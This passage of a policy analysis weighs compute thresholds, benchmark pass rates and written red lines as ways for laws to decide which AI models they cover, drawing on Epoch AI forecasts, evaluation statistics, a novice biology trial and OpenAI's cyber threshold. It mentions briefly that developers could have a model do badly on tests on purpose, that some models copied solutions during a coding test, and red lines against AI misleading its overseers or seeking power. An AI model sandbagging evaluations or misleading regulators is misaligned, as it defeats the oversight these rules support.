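| Scored lower than GPT-4o | 3 | 21 |

By this standard, the threshold missed five of the nine capable models and covered three of the 24 others. The missed models were o3-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score of all 33, but Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably under 10^25 FLOP because the model is small.

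These error rates are only indicative. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept with known failures, and they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily. DeepSeek-R1 scored near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. With enough tokens, it would probably have been a sixth miss, since it is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. The scores also measure general ability, so a "miss" is a capable model but not necessarily a dangerous one.

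The threshold identifies companies better than it identifies models. Three of the five missed models came from OpenAI and Google, which both had other models above the threshold. Only DeepSeek and Alibaba had a capable model in the table but no model on Epoch AI's list. A law that places duties on developers, as California's does, would therefore reach more of the relevant companies than the count of models suggests, if those duties extend to a covered developer's smaller models.

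Lowering the threshold would cover some of the missed models but also some weaker ones. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, but also Llama 3 70B, which used about 6.3 × 10^24 and scored only 25.5% on the mathematics test, against 66.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

### How many models each line covers

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out. It rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Developers of the others had published too little, so Epoch AI estimated their training compute from test scores, reported costs or the computing resources each company was likely to have. An official without access to company records would have the same difficulty.

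Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts, under three scenarios, how many models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26. It projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and running time. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010.

| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
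|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. The conservative scenario assumes spending levels off after developers finish the computing clusters already under construction. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and counts as one model all versions built on the same main training run. A law that treated each version as a new model would cover more models.

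Forecasts for the EU's lower threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because they want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Epoch AI's median forecast has 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later, so the higher threshold would probably meet their aim for less than a year.

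### Lines that move with the largest model

A relative threshold would avoid this growth. A law could cover the ten largest models at any time, much as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. Or it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The JRC study and Heim and Koessler both discuss this second option.

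Historically, about three notable models a year have used training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is about 11 such models, with a range from 3 to 56. That would be far more manageable than the 235 models it expects above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by then, though the 235 is a running total and the 11 is for a single year.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would have covered both Llama and Qwen when Qwen came out in September 2024. The largest run on Epoch AI's list was then Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. In February 2025, Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25, and both models would have fallen below it.

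A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that winter could not have known whether the rule would apply, because that depended on a competitor's unreleased model. Erben and colleagues raise this objection, and add that leading companies might time their announcements to shift the threshold. The rule also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, but many developers don't publish this figure.

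A relative line also has a problem if the purpose is to control a particular danger. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability, and the line is also at 10^26. If methods become three times as efficient each year, two years later a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the same ability. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the line rises over the same period to about 2.1 × 10^27, or 190 times what the ability then requires. The rule would still cover the most advanced models but would miss many that have the dangerous ability.

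### The case against compute

The main objection is that developers keep finding ways to improve a model while adding little to its counted compute. In a 2025 essay with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA-diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH-level-5. The essay estimates that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main run. The same amount of ordinary training would have barely changed the scores.

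Part of o1's improvement came from the compute it uses to work through a problem at length before it replies, which its training total doesn't include. Tools such as web search and programming environments can also improve results without more training. Two companies could therefore offer the same model with very different abilities, and both versions would fall on the same side of a training compute threshold.

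Erben and colleagues reply that these methods are applied after training, often by customers, and so fall outside a threshold for model developers. That is a fair answer when a customer builds the tools, but it is weaker for a model like o1, because the developer trained it to use long reasoning and sells it on that basis.

Gradual improvements in training methods create a separate problem. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Regulators could account for a steady trend by revising the threshold. A change in how developers spend their compute is harder to correct for, because the same total compute can then correspond to very different abilities.

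### What the defenders say

Heim and Koessler accept most of these facts, as does the JRC study, which Heim co-wrote. They defend compute as a first filter because regulators can use it earlier and more cheaply than the alternatives.

An advantage of using training compute is that a regulator can hear about a model before the main training run begins, because the developer can already estimate how much compute it will use. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer typically knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks before, small trial runs give a better estimate. In the last two weeks, it has committed the chips and can estimate total compute with high confidence.

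Measuring compute also takes little extra work, since developers already track it to manage their budgets. Compute is closely related to cost, too. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, on assumptions they describe as optimistic. These costs keep most small companies under the threshold, but less so over time, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

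Their argument about evasion is only partly convincing. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately do badly on a test without weakening the model. But the developer can also change its methods and shift work into forms the rule doesn't count, such as training a large teacher and releasing only the small model distilled from it. Erben and colleagues concede that each definition of compute gives developers an incentive to design around it.

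The filter argument works well for false positives but less well for false negatives. For false negatives, Erben and colleagues point to the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. The Commission could have used that power on Qwen or o3-mini, but only if officials had noticed them by some means other than compute. Epoch AI also accepts that compute can help identify models that deserve scrutiny, but warns that compute may become less useful even for this.

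### Adjusting the line for efficiency

Regulators could try to correct for better methods by using "effective compute", which is

actual training compute × efficiency multiplier.

The multiplier is how many times more compute the base year's methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its methods were four times as efficient as the base year's, its effective compute would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

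The simplest version applies one yearly rate to every model, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold on a schedule. Developers could still read the threshold from a published table, but it would depend heavily on the rate chosen, and the rate is uncertain. To match what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2024, the 2026 threshold would have to be about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year, and about 3.6 × 10^23 if it improves 5.3-fold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, so the lower threshold could cover a very large number of developers. A common rate also wouldn't have helped with Llama and Qwen, because the two models were released two months apart and would have been adjusted by almost the same amount.

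A separate multiplier for each model would be more accurate. Epoch AI did something similar when it inferred training compute from test scores to fill gaps in a database. Its method gives about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen and 2.6 × 10^25 for Llama, which would correctly put these two similarly able models on the same side of the EU's line. But the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it would be unclear which side many models near the line belong on. The regulator would also need test results, so it could no longer apply the threshold before training, and a developer could lower its multiplier by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

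Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. Researchers haven't agreed which test should define equal performance, or whether to measure it before or after fine-tuning. Outsiders may also need a company's trade secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute more suitable for a company's internal decisions, such as when to run its next safety tests.

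More efficient training methods give reasons both for and against lowering the threshold. They make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which favors a lower threshold. They also bring capable models within reach of small companies and universities, so a lower threshold would put duties on more of them and create more work for officials. Erben and colleagues give priority to the workload and propose a higher threshold, with reviews twice a year that consider efficiency, the number of models covered and their measured abilities. Developers could still check a single published figure before training, but a model like Qwen2.5-72B would be even further below it.

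## How much can a pass rate on a test tell a regulator?

Training compute often ranks similar models wrongly, so a regulator might prefer to test the models themselves. A pass-rate rule is easy for lawmakers to understand and for officials to apply. For example, a law might cover any model that finds the planted flaw in at least 25 of 50 programs. But the count could change with a different set of 50 programs, a second run on the same set, or a better prompt. A law that specifies only "at least 50% on test X" doesn't settle which programs, how many runs, or which prompt to use.

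### How far a score can stray from the true rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. On this view, a model's true rate is the share of the whole pool it would solve, and its test score is an estimate of that rate. Much of the current practice in reporting error margins for AI tests goes back to this paper.

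The likely size of the error follows from a short calculation. Score each task 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and call the true rate p. The average score is then p. A pass is 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a failure is p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

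If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes on n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the pass rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error, a typical distance between the score and the true rate, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The law should cover a model with a true rate of 55%. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.0 percentage points and the line is five points away, so about one time in five the model finds 24 flaws or fewer and the law misses it. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the model scores below the line about one time in ninety. If the law said "more than 50%", a score of exactly 25 out of 50 would also fall outside it, and the chance of missing this model on 50 tasks would rise from 20% to 28%.

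Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and models very close to the threshold remain hard to classify. With a threshold of 50%, a model with a true pass rate of 51% would score below it on a 500-task test nearly a third of the time.

Testers often report a 95% confidence interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error depends on the true pass rate, which testers don't know, so they use the observed score instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to this method for small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.) They simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

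The standard formula doesn't work when a model passes or fails every task. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which in this case is 0% to 16%. The choice of interval hardly matters for a threshold of 50%, since for 25 passes out of 50 the standard interval is 36% to 64% and the Wilson interval is 37% to 63%. It matters much more for a threshold near zero, such as a rule that applies once a model can complete 5% of a set of very dangerous tasks.

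### Related tasks, repeated runs and shared questions

Tasks are often related, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the 50 flaws came from ten programs with five flaws in each. A model that can analyze a program well might find all five. In the extreme case, where it finds either all or none of the flaws in each program, the test contains only ten independent results and the standard error rises from 7 points to 16.

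Miller's correction adds a term to the variance for questions in the same group:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The extra term is positive if the model tends to pass or fail related questions together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected intervals were unreliable for small tests.

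Results also vary between runs on the same tasks, especially for agents, models that use tools and work in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

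Testers can reduce this variation by running each task several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty varies evenly, running each task twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. With many runs, the standard error for the 50-task test could fall from about 7 points to about 4.

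A law could avoid the remaining error by defining the trigger as the model's average score on exactly those 50 programs. Enough repeated runs would then settle almost any case, but officials would still have to judge whether the result carried over to other programs.

Lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is a poor substitute for running the test repeatedly. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied at a temperature of zero, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature because it changes the behavior that the test should measure.

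The law also needs to specify how many attempts a model gets. Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved an average of 63.5% of the problems in a single attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model, solved 34.4% in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five. Either model could be above or below a 50% threshold, depending on how attempts are counted. If an attacker can easily retry, success in any of several attempts is the better indicator of danger.

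Regulators can measure the difference between two models more precisely by testing both on the same questions, because the models tend to do badly on the same ones. Miller recommends calculating the difference in scores on each question, then the standard error of the mean difference. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

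This would help if a law set its line at the score of a reference model, though small tests would still miss real differences. With the same correlation and evenly varying difficulty, Miller's formula shows that a test of 198 questions, the size of the science test GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect a gap of about 12.9 points or more with one run per model. With ten runs each, the detectable gap falls to about 6.8 points. Detecting a gap of three points takes about 730 questions, even in a favorable case with no variation between runs. (Miller's own figures are somewhat higher, at 13.2 points, 7.5 points and 969 questions, because the paper subtracts too little for the correlation.)

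### Effort and settings

More tasks don't help if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. The prompts, tools and effort they use to do this are called elicitation, and weak elicitation lowers the score even when nobody intends it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising an agent's budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%.

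In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the score by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a doubling adds four points and a model scores 46% with 1 million tokens. It would score 50% with 2 million and 58% with 8 million. Whether a law with a 50% threshold covered this model would depend on the token budget, which the law might not specify. AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with small token budgets could lead policymakers to underestimate new models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

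A fixed budget makes scores comparable and limits the cost. AISI itself uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle, though it accepts that the cap understates their ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. A fixed budget would therefore underestimate the newest models most, and a frontier law is usually about those models.

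Two competent testers can get very different scores for the same model, even with the same budget. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and it averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't identify which ones because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. If a law covered models that score above 60%, it would cover this model based on Anthropic's figure but not Epoch AI's.

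Scoring rules can have a similar effect. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would earn 25%, yet Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat. The model often failed to put its answers in the required format, and the scoring program gave those answers no points. A regulator could mistake this formatting problem for a lack of scientific knowledge.

### Leaked, broken and outgrown tests

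If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model can pass by remembering them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The tasks come from public software projects that AI developers commonly use as training data, so they could have leaked without anyone cheating.

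OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole test. In one task, the grading program required a function to be named "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct solution could fail. If none of the flawed tasks could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The leading score was already 80.9%. The leaks raised scores and the flaws lowered them, so neither problem was clear from the total score.

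OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some graders were too strict, and others accepted incomplete work. Passing every sound task would give a model only about 70%, so at least 10 points of the best score came from broken tasks.

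The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes. The analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings for this reason. A legislature that wrote OpenAI's recommended test into law in February would have had to replace it by the summer.

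Even a sound test becomes less useful once the leading models all do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied this problem, called saturation, in 60 tests of language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). For each test, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 tests.

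Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the tests were private, so the evidence is weak. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which raises R and lowers the index. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.84 for a test with 400 questions and 0.41 for one with 10,000.

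Saturation is a smaller problem for a fixed threshold than for a ranking. If every leading model can find 95% of realistic flaws, a law with a 50% threshold should cover them all. Akhtar and colleagues similarly say that saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. But a regulator that wants to raise the threshold, or to cover only models well ahead of the rest, needs a harder test.

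Replacing tests helps with both leaks and saturation. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the JRC, Vanschoren (2025) suggests updating safety tests and their thresholds every six months. This would make the thresholds somewhat less legible, because 50% on the new test may represent a different ability from 50% on the old one, and a developer planning a model can't know which test will apply at release. Combining several tests would make the result less dependent on any one of them, but wouldn't remove errors they share.

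### From passing a test to causing harm

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. Truong and Koyejo also adopt the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an ability only if that ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Yi-34B-Chat's result doesn't meet this standard as a measure of scientific knowledge, because much of the difference in scores came from formatting.

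A test that measures an ability well can still be a poor guide to harm. In a cyberattack, for example, an attacker must not only find a flaw but also reach the target, use the flaw and often avoid defenders. Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones may still help with an attack. Vanschoren therefore recommends testing for specific dangers as well as general ability, and cites a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that called for evidence that test results carry over to real conditions.

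Results from software tests may be an especially poor guide to how models perform on slower kinds of work. According to The Decoder, AISI's study found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is missing or delayed. A high score on finding software flaws is weak evidence of how well a model can help someone grow a pathogen, because an agent can test a suspected flaw in seconds, while a person following the model's advice may wait days to learn whether it worked.

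### Turning an error margin into a rule

Once a regulator has chosen a test and fixed its settings, it still has to decide what to do when a score is too close to the threshold to be sure which side the model is on. The law can require the regulator to prove that the model is above the threshold, or the developer to prove that it is below.

Whoever has the burden of proof must calculate a one-sided confidence bound for the true rate. An authority with the burden calculates a lower bound, and the law applies only if that bound is above 50%. A developer with the burden calculates an upper bound, and the model is exempt only if that bound is below 50%. Bowyer and colleagues explain that comparing a bound with a fixed value is equivalent to a standard statistical test.

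For a model exactly on the 50% line, the standard error on 50 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or 7.1 points. A one-sided bound with 95% confidence uses 1.645 standard errors, or 11.6 points. The authority therefore needs a score above 61.6%, or at least 31 passes, and the developer needs a score below 38.4%, or at most 19 passes. The table shows how often each of these rules, and one that uses the score alone, would cover a model with a true rate of 55%, which the law should cover, and one with a true rate of 45%, which it shouldn't.

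| Who has the burden of proof | Tasks | Law applies from | Covers the 55% model | Covers the 45% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (score alone) | 50 | 25 passes | 80% | 28% |
| Authority | 50 | 31 passes | 20% | 1% |
| Developer | 50 | 20 passes | 99% | 80% |
| Nobody (score alone) | 500 | 250 passes | 99% | 1% |
| Authority | 500 | 269 passes | 72% | Under 0.1% |
| Developer | 500 | 232 passes | Over 99.9% | 28% |

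On the 50-task test, any model with 20 to 30 passes is covered if the developer has the burden of proof and exempt if the authority has it. Giving the burden to the authority leads to more false negatives, and giving it to the developer leads to more false positives. The better choice depends on what coverage leads to. The developer can reasonably bear the burden when the duty is only to file a report, but the case is stronger for making the authority prove its claim before it blocks a release. Existing proposals roughly follow this pattern. The EU's compute presumption leaves the developer to argue for an exemption from its duties, while the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary justify an order suspending a model.

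Who bears the burden of proof also affects who wants a longer test. If the authority bears it, the developer of the 55% model benefits from a short test, because the law would cover the model 20% of the time with 50 tasks but 72% of the time with 500. If developers bear it, the developer of the 45% model has a reason to pay for more tasks, because going from 50 to 500 raises the model's chance of an exemption from 20% to 72%.

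The law should also state the confidence level and the formula. The usual 95% is a scientific convention that doesn't reflect how bad each error would be. At 80% confidence, the authority would need only 28 passes out of 50, and the law would cover the 55% model half the time and the 45% model about 8% of the time. The figures in the table use the Wilson formula. An exact method that keeps the authority's error rate at or below 5% would require 32 passes instead of 31, so a developer whose model had 31 passes could have good reason to challenge the choice of formula in court.

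These bounds account only for chance, and a longer test can make other errors worse. Suppose the developer has the burden of proof and poor settings lower the 55% model's expected pass rate to 45%. That ten-point drop is the size of the gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model would wrongly win an exemption about 20% of the time on 50 tasks and 72% of the time on 500, because the longer test estimates the wrong rate more precisely. A developer that wants an exemption should also have to show that it gave the model suitable tools, enough attempts and a large enough token budget.

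## Can a red-line capability be written so that people agree when it is crossed?

A precise test score can be weak evidence of danger. A red line names the danger itself in a sentence. Most voters could say whether a company should sell a model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon, and a minister could defend that line in an interview. The sentence also keeps its meaning when developers find cheaper ways to train models or when models become too capable for a test to measure. But people who agree on a red line may disagree about whether a particular model has crossed it.

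### The wording of the main red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement with five red lines at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers.

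Some of these lines concern what a system can do, and others concern what it does. The signatories objected to a system being able to carry out cyberattacks, which testers can check in a laboratory. They also objected to a system taking actions to gain power, which testers may see only by watching the system in use. The word "able" is ambiguous too, because a model might manage an attack only after testers switch off its safeguards. In that case, customers couldn't use it for an attack, but someone who stole the model could.

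The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the choice and wording of the lines to governments. People with different worries could therefore sign the same text, but this postponed the argument over what each line means.

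The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer normally defines its own tiers in terms of model capabilities, so two developers can follow the Code and still draw different lines. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

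Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which capability thresholds trigger stronger security and controls on release. The table compares the wording of the biological weapons thresholds in the 2025 version of each framework. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it shows the lower of two thresholds.

| Document | Whose ability matters | How much help crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
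| Beijing statement | Any actor | A substantial increase in the ability to design weapons of mass destruction |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater potential impact |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
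| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

The companies are more specific than the Beijing signatories about who receives the help. A model that greatly helps a trained virologist but is useless to a beginner could cross the Beijing line while staying below OpenAI's "High" threshold. But none of the documents gives a number for "substantial", "significant" or "meaningful", and whether a model has crossed the line often depends on that word. Legal theorists would call these lines standards rather than rules. Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in 2026, uses a composite index of test scores alongside its written thresholds.

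The size of the harm differs too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at just over 50 casualties or $1 billion. An attack that injured 500 people would be a catastrophe under the bill but fall short of the harm OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures address smaller harms.

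### Biological weapons, from sentence to verdict

To reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anyone applying this threshold to a model has to settle five questions.

One source of disagreement is who the actor is. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which could describe a first-year biology student or a laboratory technician with ten years of experience. Its higher threshold, "Critical", concerns experts who develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. Testing with students would provide little evidence about the danger from experts.

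The amount of help required is also unclear. "Counterfactual" means that only the difference the model makes matters, so repeating a textbook doesn't count. But OpenAI doesn't say whether a novice's chance of success must rise by half, double or increase tenfold for the difference to be meaningful.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of 2021, which prevents the line from drifting. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the model before it. No model would look like a large step over its predecessor, but together they would raise the chance 3.7-fold. But with a fixed baseline, a tester in 2026 has to recreate conditions that no longer exist, for instance by blocking the AI summaries in search engines.

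Someone must then choose the tests. OpenAI starts with automated ones, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as having experts try to draw out dangerous help or running studies in a physical laboratory. The red line therefore still relies on pass rates, with the same problems of small samples and weak elicitation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework gives no details of these tests. Without them, outsiders can't work out what score would count as crossing the red line.

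Finally, somebody must decide whether the line has been crossed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a finding that also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

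### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to compare novices who have it with a similar group who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

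The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

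The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. If "meaningful" help means a tenfold increase, the trial is good evidence that these models didn't give it to these people on these tasks, but if it means a doubling, the trial can't settle whether they did.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as they had.

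Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing the data.

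Some of the trial's limits make the danger look smaller than it is. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might get more out of the same model. Newer models are also better, and two came out during the trial and were made available to the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk. Other limits make the danger look larger, since the participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project.

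The trial also shows how much the choice of test matters. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, including tests of troubleshooting. A company that relied on those scores might have concluded that its model helps novices a great deal. But in the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to handle it.

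### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", has been tested in practice. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

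On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model in development. "Cannot rule out" is a useful third verdict between "crossed" and "not crossed". It in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer, because safeguards begin while the evidence is still incomplete. After more tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model met the threshold. It released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

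In September, OpenAI restated the threshold more loosely, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human help could meet that description but not the framework's "without human intervention", and "well-protected" is broader than "hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI quoted the full conditions further down the same page but didn't specify which one Astra had met. The evidence it described mostly concerned flaws in individual pieces of software.

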